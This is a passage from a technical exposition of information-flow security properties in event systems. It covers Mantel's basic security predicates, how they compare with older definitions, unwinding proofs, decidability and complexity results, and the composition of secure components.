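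Separability requires that, for any τ₁ and τ₂ in Tr, every sequence t with t↾L = τ₁↾L and t↾H = τ₂↾H is also in Tr. Again there are no don't-care events, so BSD and BSIA allow no repairs.

Separability implies both BSD and BSIA. For BSD, suppose β.c.α is possible. Then β.α combines the low-level events of β.c.α with the high-level events of β, so by separability it is possible too. For BSIA, suppose β.α is possible and c is admissible after β. Then there is a possible trace γ.c in which γ has the same high-level events as β. Since β.c.α combines the low-level events of β.α with the high-level events of γ.c, it is also possible by separability.

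For the converse, start with τ₁ and use BSD to delete its high-level events from last to first, which leaves τ₁↾L. Then insert the high-level events of τ₂ from first to last, each at its position in t. Before each insertion of an event h, the part of τ₂ before h contains exactly the high-level events already inserted, so h is admissible and BSIA gives a possible trace. After the last insertion, that trace is t.

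Two other rows need hardly any proof. The older definition of generalized noninference matches R for the high-input view word for word, and the four clauses in the older definition of forward correctability are BSD, BSI, FCD and FCI.

### Where the wording of the old definition matters

The library of Bračevac and colleagues lists an older definition beside each assembled property. It contains proofs that the assembled properties are well formed, but no proofs that they agree with the older definitions. Whether two of the eight properties agree with them depends on details.

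The listed formula for generalized noninterference takes a possible trace t₁.t₂ and a sequence t₃ that differs from t₂ only in its high-level inputs. It requires a possible trace t₁.t₄ such that t₄ has the same low-level events and high-level inputs as t₃, in the same order. New don't-care events can therefore occur at the start of t₄, before the changed input. BSI is stricter because the inserted input must come directly after the unchanged past.

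Suppose a system has three events, a high-level input h, another high-level event n and a visible event l. Its traces are all sequences of these events except those that begin with h and contain l. BSI fails, because ⟨l⟩ is possible but no trace that begins with h contains l. The listed formula holds, because if t₁ is empty, putting n in front of t₃ gives a possible trace, and otherwise t₃ can stay unchanged.

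BSI seems right to reject this system, because a high-level user who sends h before anything else happens blocks l permanently and can thereby signal to the observer. As McLean notes, McCullough's original definition allows changes to high-level outputs only after the changed input. With that restriction, generalized noninterference is equivalent to BSD and BSI together, and Mantel's theorem is correct.

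The same system separates the two versions of generalized noninterference in the table. It satisfies D and I, because one can always put n at the front, but not BSI. The two versions have the same view and perturbations, and differ only in whether a repair may change events before the perturbation.

For nondeducibility on outputs, the older definition and the one rebuilt from the predicates agree only if the system never refuses a low-level user input. Take a system whose traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩ and ⟨h.u⟩, where u is a low-level user input and the only visible event. The older definition only combines runs that have the same user inputs. In this system, those combinations are all existing traces, so the definition holds. But anyone who sees u knows that h has happened, so BSD fails.

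### All high-level events, or only the inputs

The table has two families of four properties, one family for each view. Properties within a family differ only in their predicates, while noninference and generalized noninference have the same predicate and differ only in the view. These relationships are not clear from the names. For example, nondeducibility on outputs and generalized noninterference both require BSD and some form of insertion.

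The choice of view can matter more than the choice of predicates. The program that turns a public seed into a secret key has no high-level inputs, so it can publish the key and still satisfy all four properties in the high-input family. The all-high view also treats creating the key as confidential. If the program publishes the key only after creating it, deleting the creation event leaves a trace the program cannot produce, so even noninference fails.

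The all-high view can also be too strict. McLean objects that noninference is too strong for systems that produce high-level output without high-level input. Suppose a system must complete an internal high-level step n before its first visible event l, whatever its users do. The system violates noninference because ⟨n.l⟩ is possible and ⟨l⟩ is not, although the observer learns only that a routine step took place. Under the high-input view, n is a don't-care event, so revealing it does not count as a leak.

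### What high-level events may depend on

Separability, nondeducibility on outputs and the perfect security property differ only in ρ, the set of events that may affect whether a confidential event can occur. For example, a service receives visible user requests u, sends visible replies r and writes confidential log entries h. Requests and replies can occur in any order, but log entries can never outnumber the requests received so far.

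Separability fails, as it did for the audit log, because no entry can occur without a request. Nondeducibility on outputs holds, because whether h can occur depends only on the requests and the earlier log entries, and ρ contains both. Writing an entry also doesn't affect which requests and replies can follow.

Now suppose the log records replies instead, so it never has more entries than there have been replies. Then h can occur after ⟨r⟩ but not at the start. The empty trace and ⟨r⟩ contain the same requests and log entries, namely none, so h counts as admissible at the start under nondeducibility on outputs, and that property fails. The perfect security property still holds, because its ρ contains the replies too.

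The perfect security property lets the whole run so far determine which high-level events can come next, as long as those events do not affect what a low-level observer can see afterwards. The log may therefore lag behind the service, provided the service never waits for it. If the service could send its second reply only after logging the first, then ⟨r.h.r⟩ would be possible and ⟨r.r⟩ would not, so an observer who saw the second reply would know that there is a log entry. A designer who doesn't mind this can make h a don't-care event.

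Zakinthinos and Lee presented the perfect security property as the weakest property that stops all information flow from high-level users to low-level ones. An observer of the log can still deduce something about it, since she knows that it is empty until the first reply. But no high-level user can use this to send her a message, because the high-level events depend on the low-level ones and not the reverse.

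McLean considered separability close to ideal for nondeterministic systems because it is strong and simple. He knew that it excludes systems in which low-level events affect high-level ones, but thought this less restrictive than it looks because high-level users can read the low-level channels. Reading those channels does not help a system that has to write its log on a high-level channel, so the perfect security property seems the better choice for such systems.

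### Which properties imply which

The implications between predicates now give an ordering of the properties:

- BSD and BSI for the all-high view ⇒ separability ⇒ nondeducibility on outputs ⇒ perfect security property ⇒ noninference ⇒ generalized noninference
- BSD and BSI for the all-high view ⇒ forward correctability ⇒ generalized noninterference ⇒ interleaving-based generalized noninterference ⇒ generalized noninference

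Both chains start from BSD and BSI under the all-high view, a combination that has no established name. In the all-high chain, BSI implies BSIA, which then weakens as ρ grows at each step. BSD then implies R, and R still holds when the high-level events other than inputs become don't-care. The high-input chain begins with the step from the unnamed combination to forward correctability. This implication holds because BSD and BSI need no repairs under the all-high view, so one can delete any later high-level events and then make the required change directly before a low-level input. Dropping FCD and FCI from forward correctability leaves BSD and BSI, which weaken to D and I, and D implies R.

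Otherwise the chains are separate. The system that must complete n before its first l satisfies forward correctability but not noninference, if it accepts high-level inputs at any time and they have no effect. Conversely, the system with only the traces ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩ and ⟨l⟩ satisfies noninference. If h is an input, this system fails both versions of generalized noninterference, because h cannot occur before l.

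Even separability does not imply generalized noninterference. The system with the traces ⟨⟩ and ⟨h⟩ is separable, but BSI fails because the system refuses a second h. If a system never refuses a high-level input, the perfect security property implies forward correctability. In a possible trace β.v.α, where v is a low-level input and α contains no high-level inputs, BSD allows all high-level events to be deleted from α. Since the system cannot refuse an input c after β, BSIA then allows c to be inserted directly before v. An input there can be deleted in the same way, using only BSD. For such systems, the top three named properties of the all-high chain therefore imply every property in the high-input chain.

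### What the earlier frameworks can express

McLean sorts his selective interleaving functions, which build a new run from two given ones, into types. A type specifies, for each input and output channel, whether the new run copies the channel from one of the two runs or leaves it free. Four of the properties have a simple description in these terms:

| Property | High-level inputs | High-level outputs | Low-level inputs and outputs |
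|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | from run 1 | from run 1 | from run 2 |
| Generalized noninterference | from run 1 | free | from run 2 |
| Noninference | none | none | from run 2 |
| Generalized noninference | none | free | from run 2 |

Separability is the strongest of the four properties and generalized noninference is the weakest. Noninference and generalized noninterference lie between them, and neither implies the other. This ordering follows from whether the high-level inputs come from another run or disappear, and whether the high-level outputs are fixed or free.

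Separability implies generalized noninterference in McLean's framework but not in Mantel's ordering, because the two define generalized noninterference differently. McLean takes the new high-level inputs from a run of the system, so the system can accept at least that sequence of inputs. Mantel's version inserts any high-level input at any point, so it also requires that the system never refuse a high-level input. McLean also works with sequences of states, while Mantel uses Zakinthinos and Lee's event-based versions of the definitions.

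A type treats a channel the same way throughout a run, so it cannot specify that a repair must wait until after the next low-level input, as forward correctability requires. This limitation comes from the types rather than from interleaving itself, since closure under arbitrary sets of interleaving functions can express every security property if the set of traces is countable. But such a set may need a separate function for each system, in which case a simple table of copied channels no longer suffices.

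Zakinthinos and Lee's framework is general because it allows any condition on the set of runs that fit an observation. Separability requires this set to contain every interleaving of the observation with every possible high-level behaviour. Mantel's predicates fit this framework well because a correction never changes a visible event, so the original trace and the corrected one always belong to the same low-level equivalent set. Mantel's kit also divides the condition into parts that recur in other properties.

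Mantel later proved that his kit can represent every property that an event-based version of McLean's framework can represent. The kit can also represent forward correctability, which that version cannot. But the library omits Sutherland's nondeducibility and McCullough's restrictiveness. Nondeducibility fits the pattern badly because it only requires that a high-level history fit somewhere into an observation, whereas the kit's insertion predicates test each place separately. The formal definition of a BSP is liberal enough to allow nondeducibility as a new BSP, but adding it would only give it another name. The omission matters little if McLean is right that nondeducibility is extremely weak.

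### Choosing a property

Listing all eight properties in one table with a uniform notation makes them easier to compare, but does not tell a designer which one her system needs. The strongest is often the wrong choice, as with the log.

Grewe and colleagues, including Mantel, write that no single closure condition seems to be best for all purposes. Mantel's thesis analyses the advantages and disadvantages of the known properties. Mantel (2000) also investigates whether the assembled definitions are compatible with a system's other required properties. This can quickly rule out some candidates. For example, a system that must sometimes refuse a confidential event cannot satisfy BSI.

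The kit lets a designer choose a security property by answering questions about her own system instead of picking from a list of names. She has to decide which events are secret, whether it matters if someone learns that a secret event did *not* happen, what secret events may depend on, and whether an alternative explanation of what an observer sees may assume a different past. If no named property matches her answers, she can assemble a new one from the predicates. Mantel did this when he weakened forward correctability to get a new property that is still preserved under composition.

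Her answers can still be wrong. If she treats the key in the earlier example as don't-care, she can prove every property in the high-input family for a system that publishes the key. But the view is a short list of events, so someone who knows what the key is for can spot the mistake without reading the proof.

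## Unwinding: proving a predicate one step at a time

A direct proof of BSD requires a repair for every trace β.c.α in which c is the last confidential event. Most systems that contain a loop have infinitely many traces, so the proof needs an induction on the length of α. Mantel calls such inductions tedious. Each system needs its own, and the prover has to work out what the original and repaired runs must have in common at every stage.

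Unwinding does the induction once, for all systems. For a particular system, one then only has to choose a relation between states and check some conditions on it, most of which concern one transition at a time. Goguen and Meseguer introduced the technique in 1984 for deterministic systems, and Mantel extended it to his predicates in 2000.

### State-event systems

The event systems used so far have no states, so unwinding needs a richer model. A state-event system consists of

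- a set S of states with an initial state s₀,
- a set E of events with inputs I and outputs O, as before, and
- a set T of transitions (s, e, s′), each of which means that event e can take the system from state s to state s′.

Write s –e→ s′ for such a transition, and s =τ⇒ s′ if the events of the sequence τ, in order, lead from s to s′. T contains at most one transition for each state s and event e, so an event has a fixed effect, although several different events may be possible in the same state. The traces of the system are the sequences that can occur from the initial state:

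Tr = { τ ∈ E* : s₀ =τ⇒ s for some state s }

The observer sees visible events but not states. A state is reachable if some trace leads to it. Each trace leads to exactly one state, but many traces can lead to the same state, and those traces all have the same possible continuations. A proof can therefore deal with states instead of traces.

### The unwinding conditions

An unwinding relation ⋉ is a relation between states. Read s ⋉ s′ as "whatever can be observed from s can be observed from s′", as long as no further confidential event occurs. Output-step consistency (osc) is the condition that justifies this reading:

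The condition **osc** requires that if s₁ ⋉ s₁′ and s₁ –e→ s₂ for a non-confidential event e, then s₁′ =δ⇒ s₂′ for some δ and s₂′ with δ↾C = ⟨⟩, δ↾V = ⟨e⟩↾V and s₂ ⋉ s₂′.

So s₁′ must be able to match every step from s₁, and the two resulting states must be related again. If e is visible, δ consists of e and possibly some don't-care events. If e is a don't-care event, δ may be any sequence of don't-care events, including the empty one.

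The other conditions deal with confidential events. Grewe and colleagues use the names lrf and lrb for "locally respects forwards" and "locally respects backwards", and lrbe for a version of lrb that covers only admissible events. For every c in C:

**lrf:** if s –c→ s′, then s′ ⋉ s.

**lrb:** there is a state s′ with s –c→ s′ and s ⋉ s′.

**lrbe:** if c is ρ-admissible in s, there is a state s′ with s –c→ s′ and s ⋉ s′.

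In all four conditions, the states s, s₁ and s₁′ range over reachable states only. An event c is ρ-admissible in s if it is ρ-admissible after some trace that leads to s. If ρ picks out all events, this just means that c can occur in s. For a smaller ρ, one has to compare s with other states that the system can reach by runs with the same ρ-events, so lrbe is then not a purely local condition. (Mantel's paper of 2000 uses the name lrb for the condition that goes with BSIA.)

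According to lrf, a confidential event makes no new observation possible. By lrb, the system can never refuse a confidential event, and the event makes no observation impossible. These are the two dimensions of secrecy from the discussion of deletion and insertion, now stated for single transitions. The unwinding theorems are:

- osc and lrf imply BSD.
- osc and lrb imply BSI.
- osc and lrbe imply BSIA, for the same ρ.

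To prove the first, suppose that β.c.α is a possible trace and α contains no confidential events. Let s be the state after β and s′ the state after β.c. Then s –c→ s′, so lrf gives s′ ⋉ s. The sequence α can occur from s′, and the proof needs some α′ ≈ α that can occur from s. This follows from a lemma:

*If t ⋉ t′ and a sequence α without confidential events can occur from t, then some α′ ≈ α can occur from t′.*

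We prove the lemma by induction on the length of α. If α is empty, α′ can be empty too. Otherwise α = e.α₂, with t –e→ t₂, and α₂ can occur from t₂. By osc, there are δ and t₂′ with t′ =δ⇒ t₂′ and t₂ ⋉ t₂′, where δ has the same visible events as ⟨e⟩ and no confidential ones. By the induction hypothesis, some α₂′ ≈ α₂ can occur from t₂′. Then α′ = δ.α₂′ can occur from t′, and α′ ≈ α.

Applying the lemma to s′ ⋉ s gives an α′ ≈ α that can occur from s. Since β leads to s, β.α′ is a possible trace, and BSD holds. The other two theorems apply the same lemma to s ⋉ s′ instead.

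### A latch

Consider a latch with two states, s₀ and s₁. The secret event h moves it from s₀ to s₁, where it stays. The visible event l can occur in both states and changes nothing:

s₀ –h→ s₁, s₀ –l→ s₀, s₁ –l→ s₁

There are no don't-care events. The traces are all sequences of h and l with at most one h. There are infinitely many of them, but only three transitions to check.

For BSD, lrf requires s₁ ⋉ s₀ because of the h-transition. We can take this as the only pair in the relation. The only non-confidential step from s₁ is l, which leads back to s₁. The state s₀ can match it with an l that leads back to s₀, and s₁ ⋉ s₀ still holds. So osc holds, and the latch satisfies BSD.

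For BSIA, let ρ contain all events. Then h is admissible only in s₀, and lrbe requires s₀ ⋉ s₁. The step l from s₀ has a match in s₁, and the resulting states are again s₀ and s₁, so BSIA holds too. It holds for every ρ that contains h, since no run of the latch has a second h. If ρ omits h, then h is also admissible in s₁, where it cannot occur, and BSIA fails.

BSI fails for the same reason. The condition lrb requires an h-transition from every reachable state, and s₁ has none. Since ⟨h⟩ is a possible trace, BSI requires ⟨h.h⟩ to be one too. Adding a loop s₁ –h→ s₁ would fix this.

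If l is disabled in s₁, the secret event h blocks the visible event l. The proof of BSD still works, because s₁ has no steps left to match and so s₁ ⋉ s₀ satisfies osc trivially. The proof of BSIA fails, because lrbe still requires s₀ ⋉ s₁, and osc then requires s₁ to match the step l from s₀, which it can't. This failed match gives a counterexample to BSIA itself. The trace ⟨l⟩ is possible and h is admissible at the start, but ⟨h.l⟩ is impossible, so anyone who sees l knows that h has not yet happened.

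If we add a don't-care event n to the latch as an internal reset s₁ –n→ s₀, then s₁ can match l with the sequence ⟨n.l⟩, which leads to s₀. The pairs s₀ ⋉ s₁, s₁ ⋉ s₀ and s₀ ⋉ s₀ now satisfy osc, so BSD and BSIA hold. The reset doesn't help with BSI, because h is still not enabled in s₁.

The method also works for systems with infinitely many states. One example is the service from the previous section whose confidential log never has more entries than there have been requests. Its state is the number k of requests not yet logged. A request adds one to k, a reply leaves k unchanged, and a log entry, which is possible only if k > 0, subtracts one. Let ⋉ relate every number to every other. Requests and replies are always possible, so osc holds, and with ρ picking out all events, lrf and lrbe hold as well. This proves that the service satisfies the perfect security property.

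### Why an ordering replaces an equivalence

In a 1992 report for SRI International, John Rushby gave the best-known unwinding conditions for deterministic systems. They use an equivalence relation on states:

- The observer gets the same output in equivalent states.
- A low-level action takes equivalent states to equivalent states.
- A high-level action takes each state to an equivalent one.

Mantel's osc corresponds to the first two conditions together. He splits the third into a forward and a backward condition, which requires replacing the equivalence with a relation that need not be symmetric. His original version uses a preorder, which must still be reflexive and transitive. The version of Grewe and colleagues drops these two requirements as well, and the proof above never used them.

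Rushby lost nothing by using an equivalence. In his machines every action is always possible and has exactly one outcome, so if everything observable from s is also observable from s′, the reverse holds too. In a nondeterministic system the reverse may not hold. The latch with l disabled in s₁ satisfies BSD, and hence noninference, but no equivalence can prove this, because s₁ ⋉ s₀ would by symmetry require s₀ ⋉ s₁, and osc fails for that pair. Mantel points out that requiring an equivalence would mean having to prove the perfect security property to establish the much weaker noninference.

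The direction can also run the other way. Bossi, Focardi and colleagues, in *Bisimulation and Unwinding for Verifying Possibilistic Security Properties*, describe a store with room for n items, into which a low-level user puts items and from which a high-level user secretly takes them. In their version, a full store still accepts *produce* events but ignores them. Suppose instead that it refuses them, and let state i mean that the store holds i items. BSIA then holds with the relation

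i ⋉ j whenever j ≤ i

because a store with fewer items has room for at least as many new ones. But BSD fails. In the full state n, taking an item leads to n − 1, so lrf requires n − 1 ⋉ n, yet *produce* is possible in n − 1 and not in n. A producer who has put in n + 1 items knows that someone has taken one out, which is why Bossi and colleagues let the full store accept the event.

The direction also connects unwinding with the theory of refinement. One system refines another if each of its observable traces is also an observable trace of the other. Take two copies of the same system, one started just before a confidential event and one just after it. Disable all further confidential events in both, and treat don't-care events as internal. BSD requires that the copy started after the event refines the copy started before it, and BSIA requires the reverse wherever the event is admissible.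 (Refining the system as a whole is a different matter and can destroy its security.)

A standard way to prove a refinement is forward simulation, which relates the two initial states and then shows that the second system can match every step of the first. The unwinding conditions follow this pattern. The local condition relates the two starting states, and osc requires that the steps can be matched. Mantel could therefore reuse existing results about simulation, including their extension to systems in which an event can have several effects.

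### When a secure system has no unwinding relation

If a view has no don't-care events, the unwinding conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for BSD, BSI and BSIA. Let s ⋉ s′ mean that every sequence without confidential events that can occur from s can also occur from s′. This relation satisfies osc. Suppose s₁ ⋉ s₁′ and s₁ –e→ s₂, where e is not confidential. Then e can also occur in s₁′ and leads to a single state s₂′. If a sequence α without confidential events can occur from s₂, then e.α can occur from s₁, and hence from s₁′, so α can occur from s₂′. For this relation, BSD is equivalent to lrf, BSI to lrb and BSIA to lrbe. So if no relation satisfies the conditions for a predicate under such a view, the predicate does not hold, as with the latch.

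With don't-care events, a system can satisfy BSD although no unwinding relation exists. Let l, x and y be visible, h confidential, and n₁ and n₂ don't-care, and let the longest traces be

⟨h.l.x⟩, ⟨h.l.y⟩, ⟨n₁.l.x⟩ and ⟨n₂.l.y⟩

BSD holds because, after deleting h, one can insert n₁ if x follows and n₂ if y follows. An unwinding proof requires the initial state to match each step from the state after h. It can match l with ⟨n₁.l⟩ or ⟨n₂.l⟩. Both x and y are possible after h and l, but only x is possible after ⟨n₁.l⟩ and only y after ⟨n₂.l⟩. Neither match leads to a related state, so osc fails. Step-by-step matching requires choosing between n₁ and n₂ before x or y occurs, whereas BSD allows the choice to depend on which event follows.

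Theorists of simulation know this gap well and close it by adding backward simulation, which matches the steps of a run from its end to its beginning. If one system refines another, there is always an intermediate system that a forward simulation links to one of them and a backward simulation links to the other. Mantel notes that this combination gives a complete method for his predicates too, but the person doing the proof must then invent an intermediate system as well as a relation.

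It isn't obvious that this example should be accepted. An observer who can try x and notice if the system refuses it could sometimes tell that h has not happened, because the system accepts both x and y after h and l, but only one of them after l without h. The trace model has no such observer, but definitions based on bisimulation, which requires two systems to match each other's steps in both directions, take such differences into account. Bossi and colleagues study several of these definitions that also require every reachable state to be secure. They show that unwinding conditions characterize these definitions exactly, so a system that satisfies one of them always has an unwinding proof.

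### Which condition serves which predicate

Each of the fourteen basic security predicates has an unwinding theorem that combines osc with one local condition:

| Predicates | Local condition | View used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| R, D, BSD | lrf | (V, N, C) |
| SR, SD | lrf | (V ∪ N, ∅, C) |
| I, BSI | lrb | (V, N, C) |
| SI | lrb | (V ∪ N, ∅, C) |
| IA, BSIA | lrbe | (V, N, C) |
| SIA | lrbe | (V ∪ N, ∅, C) |
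| FCD | fcrf | (V, N, C) |
| FCI | fcrb | (V, N, C) |
| FCIA | fcrbe | (V, N, C) |

The view for the strict predicates has no don't-care events, so the conditions are also necessary for SD, SI and SIA.

R and D have the same unwinding conditions as BSD, so any unwinding proof of R also proves BSD. The system with the traces ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.h⟩, ⟨h.h.l⟩ and ⟨l⟩ satisfies R but not BSD, so unwinding cannot prove R for it, even though it has no don't-care events. Mantel recommends other proof techniques in such cases. This limitation affects noninference and generalized noninference most, because each consists of R alone.

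The forward-correctable predicates concern a confidential event c directly before a visible event v, so their local conditions cover both events at once. With c in C ∩ Υ, v in V ∩ ∇, and δ a sequence of events from N ∩ Δ, they are, for every reachable s:

**fcrf:** if s =c.v⇒ s′, then s =δ.v⇒ s″ for some δ and s″ with s′ ⋉ s″.

**fcrb:** if s –v→ s″, then s =c.δ.v⇒ s′ for some δ and s′ with s″ ⋉ s′.

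The condition fcrbe is fcrb restricted to events c that are ρ-admissible in s. In the latch with the reset, let Υ = {h} and ∇ = {l}. If Δ = {n}, fcrb holds because l is possible only in s₀, where ⟨h.n.l⟩ is also possible and, like l, leads back to s₀. The latch therefore satisfies FCI although it fails BSI. If Δ is empty, FCI fails because the latch would have to accept l directly after h, which it cannot do.

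To prove a property assembled from several predicates, one proves each predicate separately and may use a different relation each time. Generalized noninterference, for example, needs a relation for lrf and a relation for lrb, both under the high-input view. Separate relations help with the refusing store, where the ordering that proves BSIA would be useless for BSD.

### Finding the relation automatically

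The person doing an unwinding proof has to choose the relation, but for a finite system an algorithm can choose it. D'Souza and Raghavendra, in *Checking Unwinding Conditions for Finite State Systems*, observe that the union of two relations that satisfy osc also satisfies osc, so there is always a largest one. Adding pairs to a relation never violates a local condition such as lrf or lrb, so if any relation satisfies all the unwinding conditions, the largest relation satisfying osc does too.

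To find it, they delete all confidential transitions, treat don't-care transitions as silent, and compute the largest simulation relation of the resulting system. Standard algorithms do this in polynomial time. A simple one starts with all pairs of states and repeatedly removes pairs whose steps it cannot match, until no more can be removed. For the latch with l disabled in s₁, it starts with four pairs and removes only s₀ ⋉ s₁. This leaves the pair that lrf requires but not the one that lrbe requires, so BSD holds and BSIA fails.

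If there are don't-care events, a negative answer from this algorithm is not conclusive, and a definite answer requires checking the predicate itself. In *An Automata Based Approach for Verifying Information Flow Properties* (2005), D'Souza, Raghavendra and Sprick showed how to do this for finite systems by expressing each predicate through operations on sets of traces. For D, the operation deletes the last confidential event from every trace that has one. D holds exactly when each resulting sequence matches some possible trace after all don't-care events are removed from both. The traces of a finite system form a regular language (a set that a finite automaton can recognize), and the operations preserve regularity. Checking D therefore means checking whether one regular language includes another, for which there are algorithms that always terminate.

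D'Souza, Holla and colleagues (2011) present this as a method for all the basic security predicates. Its running time is exponential in the size of the system, and related complexity results suggest that this is hard to avoid. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2010) gives the complexity of checking Mantel's predicates on finite systems as PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. For the hardest problems in this class, called PSPACE-complete, all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

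van der Meyden and Zhang (2006), in *Algorithmic Verification of Noninterference Properties*, obtained exact results for several of the older definitions. They use finite machines in which every action is always possible and each user observes part of the state, so their definitions are close relatives of the assembled properties rather than the same conditions. In their version of generalized noninterference, for example, a repair may change the past.

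| What to check | Kind of system | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | finite, deterministic | polynomial time |
| Restrictiveness | finite | polynomial time |
| Nondeducibility on inputs | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Generalized noninterference | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Forward correctability | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Nondeducibility on inputs | finite, with a shared clock | PSPACE-complete |
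| Nondeducibility on strategies | finite, with a shared clock | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Restrictiveness | finite, with a shared clock | polynomial time |

The algorithm for deterministic noninterference runs two copies of the machine. Both copies perform the low-level actions, but only the first performs the high-level ones, so the second behaves as the machine would have without them. The machine is secure if the low-level user sees the same thing in both copies in every reachable pair of states. Checking this takes time proportional to |S|² · |A| for a machine with |S| states and |A| actions. A nondeterministic machine can be in many states after the same actions and observations. An algorithm for generalized noninterference therefore must track two *sets* of states, and there are up to 2^(2|S|) pairs of these sets.

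Restrictiveness is easy to check because van der Meyden and Zhang define it as the existence of an unwinding relation. It is also the strongest of the properties they study. All of these properties coincide on deterministic machines, so the difference in how hard they are to check comes entirely from nondeterminism. Van der Meyden and Zhang also suggest first merging states that look the same to the low-level user at every later step. This takes polynomial time, preserves all four nondeterministic properties in the table, and may make the exponential search that follows much smaller.

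The last three rows of the table, from Cassez and colleagues, concern systems whose users share a clock and can draw conclusions from timing. Nondeducibility on strategies protects against a malicious program on the high-level side that chooses its actions to signal to the low-level user. Suppose the high-level side sees a random bit and then chooses its own, and the low-level user sees whether the two differ. Every high-level action is compatible with every low-level observation, so nondeducibility on inputs holds. But the program can send any bit by choosing its own bit to match the random one or differ from it. Checking that no such strategy works is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

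Cassez and colleagues see their results as an argument for unwinding-based definitions. Restrictiveness implies both kinds of nondeducibility and takes much less work to check, so they recommend trying it first even when the goal is one of the weaker properties. In 2010 it was an open question whether many practical systems satisfy the weaker properties without having an unwinding relation. The recommendation seems sound for a first attempt, because the check takes little work and a positive result also establishes the weaker properties.

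### Where no algorithm exists

Programs with recursive procedure calls are usually modelled as pushdown systems, which have finitely many control states and the unlimited stack that recursion needs. D'Souza, Holla and colleagues prove in *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties* that no algorithm can decide any of the fourteen predicates for all pushdown systems.

Their proof for D starts from a Turing machine M, the standard model of a general computer. It is undecidable whether M accepts any input at all. They build a system whose traces are the prefixes of two kinds of sequence:

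- the confidential event c, followed by any sequence of configurations of M that begins with a starting one and ends with an accepting one, whether or not M could really go through it, and
- any such sequence without c, provided that it contains at least one step that M could not take.

Visible events encode all the configurations. Deleting c from a sequence of the first kind leaves a possible trace exactly when the sequence contains an invalid step. A sequence with no invalid step is an accepting computation of M, so D holds exactly when M accepts nothing. A pushdown system can generate these traces because it only has to find one invalid step. An algorithm that decides D for pushdown systems would therefore also decide whether M accepts anything, which is undecidable.

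This result does not by itself cover properties that combine several predicates, since a combination can be easier to decide than its parts. D'Souza and colleagues extended the result to the trace-based properties themselves in 2011. For other infinite-state systems, D'Souza and Raghavendra show that language inclusion reduces to checking some of the well-known properties, so an algorithm for checking those properties would also decide inclusion.

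Some reasonable secrecy properties are undecidable even for finite systems. One is weak non-inference, defined by D'Souza and colleagues, which is weaker than the usual properties and requires only that the observer can never determine the exact sequence of confidential events. All fourteen predicates are decidable for finite systems, so no conjunction of them can express weak non-inference. But it is a closure property whenever there is at least one confidential event, because the set of all sequences satisfies it. The formal definition of a BSP requires little more than closure, so it does not guarantee that a predicate can be checked automatically.

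Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every system, but a person can still prove that a particular system is secure, as with the service and its unbounded log. For this, Grewe and colleagues provide all fourteen unwinding theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle. The user supplies the relation and proves the conditions, and Isabelle checks each step. In 2018 they knew of several automatic tools, each limited to particular properties and specification languages. One, CARiSMA, checks designs in the modelling language UML against certain information-flow properties, including some of Mantel's predicates.

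By then, researchers had also used a different framework, Bounded-Deducibility Security, for substantial Isabelle proofs about a conference management system and a social media platform. That framework covers deliberate release of information but has no building blocks for assembling new properties. Mantel's kit had no Isabelle case study of that size, although Grewe and colleagues were confident that it could support one.

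## When a predicate survives composition

Unwinding proves a predicate for one system at a time. If that system consists of connected components, its states are combinations of component states, and there are soon too many to handle. Mantel also notes that vendors are often unwilling to reveal how their products work inside. An engineer would therefore like to prove a predicate such as BSD for each component and conclude that the connected system satisfies it too, but this conclusion can be wrong even for two very small components.

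Composition is difficult because repairing one component's trace may require adding or removing a message sent to another component, whose run then has to change too. The correction in the first component is therefore a perturbation in the second, which may need a correction of its own. All of Mantel's composition theorems are about whether these repairs can end.

### Two secure components that leak together

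Component A sends a message m to component B:

- The traces of A are the prefixes of ⟨h.a⟩ and ⟨m.a⟩.
- The traces of B consist of any number of b's followed by any number of m's.

Nothing flows back from B to A, so this is a relaxed cascade. The event h is secret, and the observer sees a and b. The views are:

| | Visible | Don't-care | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | m | h |
| B | b | | m |
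| Composite | a, b | m | h |

A satisfies BSD. Deleting h from ⟨h.a⟩ gives ⟨a⟩, which is not a possible trace, but inserting m gives ⟨m.a⟩, which is. B also satisfies BSD, because no b follows an m, so deleting the last m always leaves a possible trace.

The composite does not satisfy BSD. The run ⟨h.a.b⟩ is possible, since its projections ⟨h.a⟩ and ⟨b⟩ are traces of A and B. Without h, component A must send m before a, and once B has received m, B can no longer do b. No run without h therefore contains a followed by b, so an observer who sees ⟨a.b⟩ knows that h has happened. The composite thus also violates R, the weakest of the deletion predicates.

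The repair that makes A secure causes this leak. It inserts m so that a can occur without h, and m is a confidential event for B. BSD does not cover insertions. BSI does, but B violates BSI because ⟨b⟩ is a possible trace and ⟨m.b⟩ is not.

If we replace B with a component B′ that allows every sequence of m and b, then m has no effect on b in B′, so B′ satisfies both BSD and BSI. The composite can now perform ⟨m.a.b⟩, so an observer who sees ⟨a.b⟩ can no longer conclude anything about h. Replacing h with m in any run of the composite gives another run with the same visible events, so the composite satisfies BSD.

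### Views that fit together

The composition theorems have two side conditions. The first, *proper separation of views*, concerns how the components and the composite classify events. Let component i have the events Eᵢ, the traces Trᵢ and the view (Vᵢ, Nᵢ, Cᵢ), and let (V, N, C) be the view of the composite. The condition requires:

V ∩ E₁ = V₁ and V ∩ E₂ = V₂
C ∩ E₁ ⊆ C₁ and C ∩ E₂ ⊆ C₂
N₁ ∩ N₂ = ∅

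Without these requirements, one could "prove" the leaking composite of A and B secure by choosing convenient views for the components:

- *The requirement on V.* Suppose B's view lists m as visible, although the observer of the composite cannot see it. B then has no confidential events and satisfies every predicate trivially. But A's repair now changes an event that is visible for B, and no predicate covers such changes.
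- *The requirement on C.* Suppose A's view lists h as don't-care. A then has no confidential events either, and a proof about A says nothing about h.
- *The requirement on N.* Suppose m is don't-care for both components. B again satisfies every predicate trivially, and nothing ensures that B can accept the m that A inserts.

The requirement on C is an inclusion, so an event can be confidential for a component without being confidential for the composite. B may therefore have to tolerate changes to m even when nobody wants to keep m secret.

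*Theory CompositionBase*, one of the files in the Isabelle version of the kit, derives from these conditions that V = V₁ ∪ V₂, that no event is don't-care for one component and visible for the other, and that N₁ and N₂ lie inside N. This leaves four possibilities for a shared event:

| For one component | For the other | For the composite |
|---|---|---|
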